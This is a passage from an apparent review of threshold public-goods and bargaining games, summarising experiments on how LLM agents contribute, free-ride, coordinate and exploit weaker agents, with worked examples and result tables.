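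In other sessions, players had to give all 10 tokens or none, and they contributed less. With a threshold of 50, an equal split requires 5 tokens from each player, which the all-or-nothing rule forbids. In the groups that could give any amount and ended up close to the threshold, 45% of players gave exactly the equal share in the first round. An obvious split seems to help people start, even if they later stop using it.

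Alberti and Cartwright (2010), in *Does the Endowment of Contributors Make a Difference in Threshold Public Games?*, cite a meta-analysis by Croson and Marks that found typical success rates of 40% to 60%. They also report that groups succeed more often when the project is worth more relative to its cost. In their own experiment, 24 groups of five played with refunds and different budgets. Groups did relatively well with small or large budgets and worst with budgets in between. With a small budget, everyone has to give most of what they have, so nobody can rely on others to fund the project. With a large budget, a few people can fund it by themselves. With a budget in between, the contributions needed are significant, but each person can still hope to avoid giving.

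Someone who deploys several agents could use this by setting each agent's spending limit close to its share of the cost, but then a single agent that refuses to pay stops the project.

Refunds had a smaller effect on real donors. List and Lucking-Riley (2002) asked 3,000 households to donate to a university campaign. Promising a refund if the campaign fell short raised contributions by 20%. Announcing that the university already had 67% of the money, instead of 10%, raised contributions nearly sixfold. When a large sum is already in hand, the remaining donors need to rely on one another for less, and they may also be more convinced that the project is worthwhile.

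### Blurred minimums

A minimum encourages contributions only if the group loses a lot by missing it. Bagnoli and Lipman give an example in which two neighbours can buy one or two streetlights. Each values the first light at 1 and the second at 0.7. One light costs 1, and two cost 2.3. Buying both is best for the pair, with a surplus of 1.1 compared with 1 for a single light.

If the two neighbours raise the whole 2.3 at once, at least one of them pays 1 or more. That neighbour can hold back 1, lose only the second light, and be 0.3 better off. If they raise the money for one light at a time, the second light needs a further 1.3 and is worth 1.4 to the pair, and neither can hold back any of that 1.3 without losing the second light. Agents that plan to settle for a cheaper version of a project if they raise too little would have the same incentive to hold back, and raising the money in stages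 could help them too.

The minimum can also be unclear because the price is unknown. According to *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost*, contributors who don't know the cost often provide too little in every equilibrium. Suppose the backup service could cost anything from $6 to $18, with every price equally likely, and the firms must pay before they know the price, without refunds. Within that range, each extra dollar contributed raises the chance of success by one-twelfth. This is worth $0.67 to A, $0.50 to B and $0.33 to C, so no firm wants to give the dollar, although it is worth $1.50 to the three together. The average price is still $12, but the incentives are those of a linear public good. A fixed quote from the supplier would give the firms a definite minimum again.

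### Several projects and limited budgets

Participatory budgeting lets the members of a group decide which of several projects to fund. *LLMs for Resource Allocation* (Damle and Faltings, 2025) describes the standard version, in which members vote and a planner chooses projects whose costs fit a common budget. One rule repeatedly adds the project with the most value per dollar among those that still fit the budget. With $18 to spend, it would choose a $6 project worth $9 over a $15 project worth $21, leaving too little for the larger one. The paper tests LLMs as planners, so the models don't have to decide whether to contribute.

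Coordination becomes harder when each member controls part of the money. *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (Becker, Fries and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which each member has an equal share of the budget and divides it among projects. It also describes a version by Haret and colleagues in which a project counts only if it receives a minimum amount.

Suppose firms A, B and C have $6 each, and projects X, Y and Z need $15 each. Every project would benefit all three firms, but each firm has a different favourite.

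| How the agents spend | X | Y | Z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each backs its own favourite | $6 | $6 | $6 | No project goes ahead |
| Each splits its money evenly | $6 | $6 | $6 | No project goes ahead |
| Two back X and one backs Z | $12 | $0 | $6 | No project goes ahead |
| Each puts $5 into X | $15 | $0 | $0 | X goes ahead, with $3 left over |

The group has enough money to fund one project but can easily split it among too many. If each agent backs its own favourite, no agent can get a project funded by switching alone, because moving its $6 to another project brings that project to only $12, which is below the minimum. With refunds, the agents would get their money back but still wouldn't know which project to back. They could do better if they saw each project's total and had another chance to spend.

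Agents can also free-ride by letting others fund the shared project while they spend their own money elsewhere. Suppose firms A, B and C have $6 each. The shared project needs $12 in total and is worth $10 to each firm, while a private project costs $6 and is worth $5 to the firm that buys it. If all three put $4 into the shared project, each gains $10. If A and B pay $6 each, C can buy its private project as well and gain $15. But if all three buy their private projects, each gains only $5, and a firm that puts its $6 into the shared project alone gains nothing.

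Becker and colleagues propose that a coordinator compute an equilibrium and advise all members how to spend their shares, so that no member would regret following the advice. They prove that any equilibrium gives each member at least what it could secure with its own money. But if every project needs $15, a member with $6 can't fund any project alone, so this guarantee doesn't help it. Haret and colleagues prove that their game always has an equilibrium, but with minimums like these, an equilibrium can leave every project without enough money. A coordinator would therefore have to look for an equilibrium in which a project goes ahead.

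## How AI agents play threshold games

A minimum gives an agent a reason to contribute only if the agent would lose more from missing it than from contributing. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) varied the loss from missing the minimum to see whether LLM agents respond. They used the collective-risk game, which Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) introduced in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Kumar and colleagues had already tested language models on a version of the game, but at a single level of risk.

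Six players each start with 40 units. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and then everyone sees what each player gave. The players can't talk, and they never get their contributions back. If the pool reaches the target of 120 units by the end, they all keep what they have left. If it falls short, the whole group faces one lottery, and with probability $p$ they all lose what they have left. The fair share is an equal split of the target, which is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

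### When the target is worth reaching

If all six players give their fair share, each ends with 20 units for certain. If nobody gives anything, each keeps all 40 with probability $1-p$. Reaching the target is therefore better on average when

$$20 > 40(1-p), \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Players who reach the target have 20 units each, whether the risk is 90% or 10%. If nobody contributes, players have an average of 4 units at a 90% risk and 36 at a 10% risk.

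The same cutoff applies if each player looks only after itself. A player that could save the group by paying $x$ ends with $40 - x$ if it pays and averages $40(1-p)$ if it pays nothing, so it should pay at most $40p$. At a risk of 30%, that is 12 units, so six players would raise at most 72 of the 120 needed. At a risk of 50% or more, each is willing to pay at least 20, and any split of exactly 120 in which nobody pays more than $40p$ is an equilibrium. Nobody paying is also an equilibrium at every risk below 100%, as it was for the backup service.

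When the risk is zero, players lose nothing by missing the target, so a contribution makes its giver poorer and helps nobody. The same is true once the pool has reached 120 or can no longer reach it. An agent that understands this and still contributes can't be acting out of caution or concern for the group.

### Five models and 3,950 games

Huynh and colleagues used one model from each of five providers, all of the kind a company might deploy in large numbers: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, xAI's Grok 4.20 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. They used versions of Qwen and Grok without extended reasoning.

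The experiments had four sets of games. In 550 games, six copies of one model played together at 11 levels of risk from 0% to 100%. Another 900 self-play games tested changes to the prompt and the sampling settings, and in some of these the agents also answered questions about the game. In 1,000 games, one model played with five scripted partners, and in 1,500, two different models played in the same group. Every combination of conditions had ten games.

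The basic prompt called the pool a "climate account", told players that the group must reach the target, and mentioned the equal split twice. It did not tell a player what to aim for. It listed every past contribution without a total.

Huynh and colleagues report the average payoff each set of contributions would earn over many lotteries, because luck in a single lottery would distort the results.

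### The same contribution at every risk

The table shows the average contribution per player in self-play at three of the 11 risk levels. The last two columns cover all 11. "Payoff lost" is the gap between what the players earned and the most they could have earned on average, as a share of that maximum.

| Model | Given at 0% risk | At 10% | At 90% | Games that reached the target | Payoff lost |
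|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 100% | 80% |
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 20 | | 0% |

Claude, Gemini, GPT and Qwen each gave almost the same amount at every positive risk, whether or not the target was worth reaching. At zero risk, every model except GPT still contributed about as much as usual. GPT gave nothing at zero risk and about 20 units at 10%, so it responded to the presence of a risk but not to its size. Grok's contributions varied more and rose with risk, but the rise did not recur when Huynh and colleagues reran the same prompt.

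The success rate is a poor measure of how well the players did. Gemini and Grok both reached the target in every game, but Gemini players ended with 20 units on average and Grok players with 5. GPT's 70% success rate includes the ten games at zero risk, where contributing nothing was correct.

Almost all of Gemini's payoff shortfall came from funding a target that wasn't worth reaching. At a risk of 10%, its players each paid 20 units for protection worth 4. The same mistake accounts for 83% of Claude's shortfall and 63% of GPT's.

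Grok lost mostly by contributing more than necessary. Its groups typically reached the 120-unit threshold in the seventh round, after which each player gave another 13 units. At a risk of 90%, Grok players finished with 1.8 units on average. They would have averaged 4 if nobody had contributed.

Almost all Qwen groups failed in the last round. Players gave 2 units in 99% of their decisions over the first nine rounds, which usually brought the pool to 108, but 95% of them gave nothing in the tenth. Only 2 of the 110 games reached the target, although all of them would have if the players had repeated their ninth-round contributions.

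A Qwen player that has given 18 units over nine rounds has 22 left. If the other five players each give 2 again, it can give 2 and keep 20 for certain, or refuse and keep 22 with probability $1-p$. Refusing is worth 19.8 units on average when the risk is 10%, and 2.2 when it is 90%. Giving the last 2 units is therefore worthwhile even at a 10% risk, which was too low to justify starting.

GPT groups also failed at the end, in 23 of 100 games with a positive risk, but for a different reason. In games with the basic prompt, GPT players skipped the last contribution only 2% of the time when the group needed it, but 53% of the time when 2 from each of the other five players would be enough to reach the target. For example, with 110 in the pool after nine rounds, one player can safely skip if the other five each give 2. If two skip, the total is 118 and everyone faces the lottery. GPT groups that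 entered the last round exactly on pace reached the target in 92% of 99 games, while groups that were ahead of pace reached it in only 27% of 26 games.

In the games across the 11 risk levels, all 121 failures at a positive risk came from groups that had been on or ahead of pace for nine rounds, so someone monitoring the pool would have seen nothing wrong until the last decision.

### How human groups compare

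Huynh and colleagues report that in Milinski and colleagues' experiment, human groups reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%. At 90% risk, the Claude, Gemini and Grok groups reached it in all ten games, GPT groups in seven and Qwen groups in none.

Four of the five models had a higher success rate than people at 90% risk, where the target was worth reaching. But people reached the target more often at 90% risk than at 10%, while the models' success rates hardly changed. At 10%, a group does best by contributing nothing, so missing the target isn't a failure in itself. It is costly, though, if the players contribute most of the target and still fall short, as Qwen groups did.

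The models have one advantage in this comparison because six copies of Gemini behave almost identically, which makes it easy for them to hit an exact total. Six human strangers have to coordinate, and human groups in this game have often failed to do so in the final rounds. Groups that mix different models are a closer match to human groups.

### Changing the prompt

To test whether the players gave 2 units per round because the prompt mentioned that amount, Huynh and colleagues deleted both mentions of the equal split. No model's average contribution fell significantly. Gemini still gave exactly 2 in nearly every case, an amount it could calculate from the target. Qwen's average contribution rose from about 18 units to 35. Its groups then reached the target every time instead of never, but they gave so much more than needed that their average payoff fell from 10.8 to 5.2.

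Removing the words "must", "climate account" and "disaster" also changed little. At zero risk, every model except GPT still gave at least 18 units per player.

Stating the agents' goal did change how they played. Huynh and colleagues kept the neutral wording and told each agent that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". The table compares average contributions under the basic prompt and this one.

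| Model | 0% risk, basic | 0% risk, goal stated | 10% risk, basic | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, basic | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 20.6 | 19.8 | 21.2 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.0 | 20.2 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 20.0 | 7.7 | 19.8 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 18.4 | 6.4 | 18.4 | 10.1 |
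| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 31.9 | 36.7 | 38.2 | 38.7 |

When the goal was stated, Claude and Gemini almost stopped contributing at zero risk but still gave the full fair share at 10% risk. Only GPT moved from a low contribution at low risk to the fair share at high risk. At 10% risk, however, its groups gave 7.7 units per player and never reached the target, so their contributions achieved nothing. Qwen gave less at every risk level and never reached the target, while Grok kept contributing too much.

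How the models failed varied more across prompts than the averages did. Grok's contribution fell from 35 units to about 21 after one rewording that kept all the rules and both mentions of the equal split. An operator can't assume that a model that contributes too much under one prompt will do so under another.

### Correct answers and unchanged play

Huynh and colleagues also quizzed one player in each of 150 games. They asked the questions in separate calls, so the answers did not become part of the game. All five models correctly answered every question about the rules, such as the size of the target and the probability of the disaster.

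Another question asked the player to compare the average earnings from giving 2 units each round in a group that succeeds with those from giving nothing in a group that fails. Claude answered correctly every time, Gemini 99% of the time and GPT 84%. When the risk was 10%, the players judged that giving nothing would earn more in 97% of their answers in the first and fifth rounds. Yet they gave an average of 20.1 units at that risk, and 20.3 when the risk was 90%.

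Qwen's answers and play differed in a different way. In all 90 of its answers, at every risk level, it chose contributing nothing as the better plan, but the players that gave those answers contributed 18 units in every game.

The agents may have answered correctly without knowing their best move in the game, because the question laid out both outcomes and asked for a comparison, while the request for a contribution did neither. The question also specified what the group would achieve, which a player in the game has to guess. Still, Claude and Gemini would have seemed competent at the game if judged by a quiz like this, yet they lost nearly half of the available payoff when they played at low risk.

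### Scripted partners

In self-play, an agent's best move depends on what its copies do. With scripted partners, the researcher knows what the others will do and can calculate the best possible play exactly. If all five partners give 0 each round, the agent should give nothing, because even its full 40 units would not reach the target. It should also give nothing if all five give 4 each round, because their 200 units meet the target without its help. If all five give 2 each round, they contribute 100, so the agent should add the missing 20 if the risk is above 50% and give nothing if it is below.

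The table shows each model's average contribution across five risk levels. The last two columns count only contributions made after the pool had reached 120 or could no longer reach it.

| Model | Partners give 0 | Partners give 2 | Partners give 4 | Wasted late, partners give 0 | Wasted late, partners give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.1 | 15.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.9 | 20.0 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
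| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 20.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 18.1 | 20.4 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 29.9 | 32.9 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

Every model gave something in each of the 1,000 games, which also included partners programmed to copy the group. The agents played perfectly in 186 games, and in each of those the best total was the fair share of 20.

That test is harsh on early contributions. The agents did not know that their partners followed a script, and an agent might sensibly give a few units to find out whether the others would contribute. That reason doesn't apply to late contributions. When partners never contribute, the target is usually out of reach after six rounds, because all six players giving the maximum in every remaining round could add only 96 units. Claude, Gemini and GPT had nearly stopped contributing by then, but Qwen and Grok each gave more than 10 further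 units to a pool that could not reach the target of 120.

Most of the models adapted to their partners, despite the study's title. GPT contributed 20 units when its partners contributed their fair share, but only 4.5 when they contributed double. Across the partners who always gave 0, 2 or 4, partner type accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok. Risk accounted for at most 5%, including its interaction with partner type, but would have accounted for half if an agent had always played its best response. The models' clearest failure was therefore in responding to risk.

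Qwen adapted in the wrong direction, giving the most when its partners gave nothing. Grok's total depended mainly on its own first move. It opened with 4 in about half of its games and then mostly repeated that amount.

Qwen again stopped contributing in the last round. With five partners who always gave 2 units, it missed the target in 47 of 50 games, each time by exactly 2 units. Gemini reached the target in all 50 games with the same partners.

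### One late defector

A group that aims for exactly 120 wastes nothing, but one missed contribution leaves it short. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one of six Gemini players with Qwen, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, although all-Gemini groups had never missed it. Groups of five GPT players and one Qwen player succeeded in 9 of 30 games. When the pool stood at 108 before the last round and the group needed 2 from each player, Qwen players gave nothing in 92% of their decisions, compared with 0.1% for Gemini players.

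Groups of five Claude players and one Qwen player succeeded in all 30 games. Claude players tend to give about a unit more than their fair share, and that was enough to cover the shortfall.

At a risk of 90%, Claude players average 18.9 units in a group of their own copies and Gemini players average 20, so this margin lowers the average payoff by about 1.1 units. With one Qwen player in the group, Claude players average 18.6 and Gemini players 9.2. On these figures, contributing extra, as Claude does, gives a higher average payoff than playing like Gemini if more than about one group in nine contains a player like Qwen. This break-even point is approximate because the averages with a Qwen player come from only ten games each.

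A margin that protects a group from one unreliable player may also lead reliable players to stop contributing. Groups of one Claude player and five GPT players reached the target in 53% of 30 games, compared with 78% for groups of only GPT players. This could be because GPT tends to skip contributing when the others' contributions would suffice, and Claude's extra units make it look safe for several players to skip at once.

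Other models took advantage of Grok's generosity. A single GPT player among five Grok players gave only 10.5 units on average and ended with far more money than they did. The GPT player gave less from the start, whereas Claude and Gemini players mostly kept giving 2 units and stopped when the pool was full. Grok's generosity also helped weak groups, with one Grok player helping five Qwen players reach the target in 25 of 30 games.

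### Why small and large populations favour different models

All players in a group share the same pool and face the same lottery, so those who contribute less end up with more on average, unless they are all certain to lose everything if the group misses the target. At a risk of 90%, a Qwen player among five Gemini players averages 9.5 units and the Gemini players average 9.2, but Qwen's presence makes the whole group much poorer.

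Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from the mixed games to calculate what would happen if agents tended to copy the model used by higher earners, though no agent actually switched models. In the calculation, a new model occasionally enters a population that uses only one, and it either spreads to everyone or disappears.

In a population of six, all the agents play in the same group. A Qwen newcomer earns slightly more than the Gemini players, so they tend to copy it.

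In a population of 30, random groups of six form from the whole population. If one agent uses Qwen and 29 use Gemini, a Gemini agent lands in the same group as Qwen with a probability of 5 in 29. Otherwise it plays with five other Gemini agents and gets 20. Its average at a risk of 90% is

$$\tfrac{24}{29} \times 20 + \tfrac{5}{29} \times 9.2 \approx 18.1$$

The Qwen agent can never be in a group without Qwen, so it still averages 9.5, and copying now works against it. Even in a population of seven, where a Gemini agent is in a group without Qwen only one time in six, Gemini agents average about 11.

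The full calculation covers all five models and every mixture of each pair. At a risk of 90%, Qwen has the largest long-run share of the six-agent population, at 47%. Groups in that population would reach the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if someone picked the model at random. With 30 agents, Gemini makes up almost the entire population in the long run at risks of 50% and 90%. At a risk of 10%, Qwen has the largest share in both populations, because missing the target does little harm and Qwen usually contributes a little less.

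The winners depend on which models take part. In the six-agent population, GPT leads at all three risk levels if Qwen is excluded. It also leads narrowly at 50% and 90% risk if agents respond only weakly to differences in earnings.

An operator who keeps the top earner in each group would therefore tend to keep agents that contribute too little. Comparing each model's average over many different groups also accounts for the harm it does to its partners.

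### Rival explanations for the flat contributions

A player that strongly dislikes risk could sensibly pay its fair share even when the chance of disaster is low. Economists often describe such dislike with a coefficient $\gamma$, which is 0 for a player that cares only about the average and rises with caution. A player prefers a certain 20 units to a gamble on 40 when

$$\gamma \ge 1 - \log_2 \frac{1}{1-p}$$

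Paying at a 10% risk is worthwhile only if $\gamma$ is at least 0.85. A moderately cautious player with $\gamma = 0.5$ would start paying only at a risk of about 29%. Strong risk aversion is therefore consistent with how GPT played with the basic prompt, and with how Claude and Gemini played once the prompt stated the goal. It can't explain why Claude and Gemini paid at zero risk when the prompt didn't state the goal. It also doesn't fit Qwen's play, since a cautious player would not stop one payment short of the threshold.

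Arithmetic errors could explain some of the late waste, because players had to add up as many as 54 past contributions to know the total before the last round. Claude usually stopped when the pool reached 120, so a model can calculate the total from the prompt. Grok may have lost track. Showing players the running total would test this explanation, but Huynh and colleagues did not try it. Arithmetic errors can't explain contributions at zero risk, where the total doesn't matter.

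The equal split may act as a focal point, an obvious choice that players settle on without having to agree. Many of Cadsby and Maynes's human players also chose it in the first round. Gemini's play after the hints were deleted fits this explanation well. But 2 is also the middle of the three permitted amounts, so a model that picked the middle option would look like a fair sharer in the opening rounds. A game with a target of 60, or with permitted amounts of 0, 1, 2 and 6, would distinguish the two explanations.

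Training may also have taught models to contribute unless told otherwise. This would explain why one sentence about the player's own payoff nearly ended contributions from Claude and Gemini when the risk was zero. However, Huynh and colleagues tested only one version of that sentence and had no matching prompt telling agents to maximise the group's payoff, so stating any goal, selfish or not, might have had the same effect. Models also differ in how readily they contribute. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models free-ride in public goods games.

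No single explanation covers all five models, and results from five models playing one game in English can't show how common each pattern is. In the mixed games, players running the same model sat in adjacent positions, so the effect of a model's position may be hard to separate from the effect of its partners.

The scripted and mixed games all used the basic prompt, and this choice matters most for the result with one late defector. In self-play, 97% of Qwen players gave nothing in the last round with that prompt, compared with 57% with one rewording and 100% with another. With the wording that produced 57%, a single Qwen player would probably have caused fewer of the Gemini groups to fail.

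## What greater capability, longer reasoning and larger groups change

The five models in the collective-risk games were all inexpensive, and every group had six players. A firm choosing an agent needs to know whether a more capable model would do better, and whether the firms it deals with would gain or lose from the upgrade. Zhang and colleagues studied these questions in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, using more than 30 models and over 5,000 games.

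### Three games and three sweeps

Zhang and colleagues had agents negotiate over several turns in games of item allocation, treaty bargaining and participatory budgeting. They varied the agents' capability, the number of agents (up to ten) and how strongly their interests conflicted.

They rated capability with scores from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The scores follow the Elo system from chess, which turns the gap between two ratings into an expected share of wins:

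$$P(\text{1 beats 2}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_1 - R_2)/400}}$$

A model rated 100 points higher than another on LMArena should win about 64% of the votes between them, and one rated 400 points higher should win about 91%. LMArena voters judge ordinary answers, so a highly rated model may not bargain well. The researchers also varied how many tokens (small pieces of text) a model could use for reasoning.

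Competition rises when the parties want the same things. When A and B divided three nights, the best total was 15 points with different deadlines and 10 with the same deadline. In the earlier thesis version of the study, Zhang and colleagues found that more competition lowered the agents' total utility in all three games. Some of that drop would occur however well the agents bargained, because competition leaves them less to gain from trade.

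### Measuring more than a fair share

Judging whether a strong agent takes too much requires a fair division for comparison. The thesis uses the Nash bargaining solution for item allocation and treaties, and Lindahl cost sharing for budgeting. Its exploitation index measures how far agents end up from these baselines.

A simple version of such an index subtracts each party's fair gain from its actual gain. The table shows the results for the three nights, the treaty over retention and notice, and the $12 backup service. The fair gain is 7.5 points each for the nights and 0.8 each for the treaty. For the backup service, it is $2.67 for A, $2 for B and $1.33 for C.

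| Outcome | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gets Monday and Wednesday, B gets Friday | +1.5 | −1.5 | |
| A gets Monday and Friday, B gets Wednesday | −0.5 | −4.5 | |
| 90 days of retention and 5 days' notice | +0.1 | −0.4 | |
| A pays $3, B pays $5, C pays $4 | +$2.33 | −$1.00 | −$1.33 |
| Pledges of $5, $4 and $2, all refunded | −$2.67 | −$2.00 | −$1.33 |

When A gets Monday and Friday, it scores 7 and B scores 3. The agents have wasted value by giving Friday to the wrong firm, and both would score higher under the fair deal. An observer who looked only at the 7–3 split might still accuse A of exploiting B. When the pledges fall short, everyone ends up below the baseline without anyone having exploited the others.

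The results depend on the baseline. The baseline of 7.5 points for the nights applies only if the agents can toss a coin for Wednesday. Without a coin, 9–6 and 6–9 divisions both have the largest product of gains, so A's 9 points could count as exactly fair or as 3 points too many. For the backup service, A's fair payment is lower under Lindahl's rule than under the Nash solution. Comparing exploitation in budgeting with exploitation in the other two games therefore also means comparing two ideas of fairness.

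Researchers can calculate these baselines because they assign the agents' values, but a firm that suspects its agent of giving away too much usually can't, because it doesn't know what the deal was worth to the other side.

### More surplus and a less even split

More capable agents increased the joint surplus, and they also took more from weaker agents. Both can happen in the same deal. Suppose firms A and B send weak agents that settle on the midpoint of 45 days of retention and 5 days' notice, so each firm scores 0.5. A then switches to a stronger agent, which gets 90 days of retention and keeps the notice period at 5 days. A's score rises to 0.9 and B's falls to 0.4, so the total rises from 1.0 to 1.3. B still signs because it would get only 0.3 without a deal.

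Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing a more capable agent does not guarantee a Pareto improvement, a change that helps somebody and hurts nobody. They place the shift from fair to exploitative play within the range of current frontier models, so a firm could already be losing out because of it.

In Liang and Xu's study of supply contracts, the division of the surplus depended on the model's provider as well as its capability.

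The results on treaties are harder to interpret. In the conference version, treaty bargaining was more stable under differences in capability than item allocation or budgeting. But in the thesis, signs of exploitation were strongest in item allocation and the treaty game (there called "diplomatic accords"). Both findings could be true if stronger agents take more than their fair share of a treaty, but their advantage grows steadily with capability instead of jumping. Divisibility might produce that pattern, because a slightly stronger agent may win a few extra days of retention in a treaty, whereas an indivisible item such as Wednesday night goes entirely to one agent. The two versions may also differ in the models and games they include, so it isn't safe to assume that a weak agent will get a fair treaty.

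In participatory budgeting, agents lost more through poor coordination when money was scarce. Even a very capable agent with $6 can't get a $15 project funded if the others spend their money elsewhere. If no project is funded, there is no surplus for a strong agent to take, so a low exploitation score in budgeting can mean that the agents failed together, as in the last row of the table above.

Zhang and colleagues add in one of the paper's two conference abstracts that the effect of capability becomes non-monotone when competition is high, so a more capable model can do worse than a less capable one. The other abstract omits this, and neither explains it. The example of the three nights suggests a possible reason. If both firms have the same deadline, even a clever agent can't raise the total above 10 points, but the total can fall to 0 if the agents don't agree. When two strong agents both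 hold out for Monday, their skill may only make a breakdown more likely.

### More than two parties

Adding parties makes unanimous agreement harder even if every agent is reasonable. If each party independently has a 90% chance of accepting a proposal, a proposer succeeds 90% of the time with one partner but only 39% of the time with nine. Larger groups can also reduce what an agent gets back from contributing to a public good. If contributions are doubled and shared equally, each unit returns 0.5 to the giver in a group of four but only 0.2 in a group of ten.

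The thesis reports that in preliminary experiments with more than two agents, the advantages of capability can persist and sometimes grow, even though a stronger agent might be expected to have less influence in a larger group. It attributes this result to focal points and coalitions.

A strong agent can gain by creating the focal point itself. In the example of the three firms with $6 each and projects that cost $15, suppose project X is worth $10 to A and $7 each to B and C. B and C have their own favourites, but they prefer X to nothing. If A's agent is the first to propose a clear plan, in which each firm pays $5 for X, B and C may accept it to avoid another failure. A then gains $5, and B and C gain $2 each. B could have got the larger gain if its agent had proposed B's favourite first.

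Coalitions can help a strong agent take from parties it never has to persuade. In the three-firm treaty, A and B gain by trading retention for notice, which leaves C with nothing. If two votes out of three bind everyone, A's agent only has to win over B. Requiring unanimity protects C, but it also lets any party hold up the deal. Ten agents can form 45 different pairs, any of which could start a coalition, so an agent that quickly sees which partners want compatible terms could gain a lot.

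### Reasoning before negotiating

Zhang and colleagues found that larger reasoning budgets did not reliably improve bargaining. In *The Price of Thought*, Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues (2025) had pairs of identical models play three games in English, German and Italian, and found large improvements when they switched reasoning on.

In their version of Deal or No Deal, the players talk and then secretly submit the items they want. If the claims conflict, both players score 0. In Clean Up, each player sees only its own grid of objects, and they must move objects until the grids match. In Air Balloon Survival, each player has private values for the items in a sinking balloon, and they must agree on which items to keep within a weight limit.

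The table shows the English scores, out of 100, for four of the model families.

| Model | Deal or No Deal, off | On | Clean Up, off | On | Air Balloon, off | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.3 | 87.9 | 75.2 | 99.8 | 80.1 | 98.0 |
| Claude-4 | 90.1 | 94.4 | 81.9 | 85.5 | 26.2 | 83.8 |
| Qwen-3 | 22.5 | 57.9 | 35.8 | 87.9 | 0 | 88.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.5 | 24.3 | 28.1 | 4.1 | 40.9 | 2.3 |

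GPT-5's average across all games and languages rose from 61.1 to 92.5, at almost four times the cost. GPT-5-mini gained nearly as much and reached 90.5 for less money.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with bargaining. The score is the share of games that a model completed within the rules, multiplied by the quality of its play in those games. A model that breaks the rules in half its games and plays the others perfectly scores 50. Deal or No Deal gives players no second chance after a formatting mistake, so a model can raise its score a lot just by following instructions more carefully.

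The quality part rewards good joint outcomes. In half of the Deal or No Deal games, both players were instructed to maximise their combined score. In the other half, each player tried to maximise its own score, but Hakimov and colleagues graded the deal by how close it was to Pareto optimal. By that standard, giving all three nights to A is a perfect deal, since B can't gain without A losing. Air Balloon Survival does reward balance, because it uses the harmonic mean of the two players' results. Two players who each get 70% of their best possible result score 70, but if one gets 90% and the other 50%, they score 64.

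These scores don't measure whether reasoning helps an agent take more from a weaker partner, and in self-play neither partner is weaker. Hakimov and colleagues' results therefore don't contradict the finding that strong agents exploit weak ones. They conflict more directly with the finding that extra reasoning didn't reliably help, although turning reasoning on is a different change from giving a model more of it. The first few hundred tokens may be enough to check the format and add up the values, with later tokens helping much less.

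*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) fits that explanation. In its bargaining game, players claim items in a single move and lose points when they claim the same ones. GPT-oss-120B achieved a higher payoff for itself and a higher total for the pair than the smaller GPT-oss-20B did. Raising the reasoning level improved neither.

The Llama model in the table did worse with reasoning. Its reasoning version is a separate model that DeepSeek trained on output from its reasoning model R1, and Hakimov and colleagues suspect that this training is responsible. About a third of the sampled reasoning texts from that version contained loops, repeating the same thought or action at least three times. But 60% of Qwen-3's texts contained loops and it still played well, so looping can't be the whole explanation.

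### Reasoning before contributing

In the linear public goods game in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, models trained to reason usually contributed less. Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds without talking. In each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among the agents.

Before contributing, each agent joins one of two groups, which have separate pools. Members of the sanctioning group can spend a second allowance of 20 tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent gives the recipient one token as a reward or takes away three as a punishment. Each agent earns 52 tokens per round if everyone contributes everything and 40 if nobody contributes.

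| Model | Average contribution | Contributions of 5 tokens or less | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
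| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

The first four are ordinary models, and the rest are OpenAI's reasoning models from 2024 and early 2025. People in the experiment that inspired the game contributed 18.3 tokens on average.

Free-riding describes the o1 models well, but not o3-mini. At low and medium effort, o3-mini agents mostly stuck to a fixed contribution of around 10 tokens. They contributed more as their reasoning effort increased, while earning less. The payoffs suggest that punishment caused much of the loss. Each token contributed costs the giver 1 and returns 1.6 to the group, so with an average contribution of $c$, agents earn on average

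$$40 + 0.6c$$

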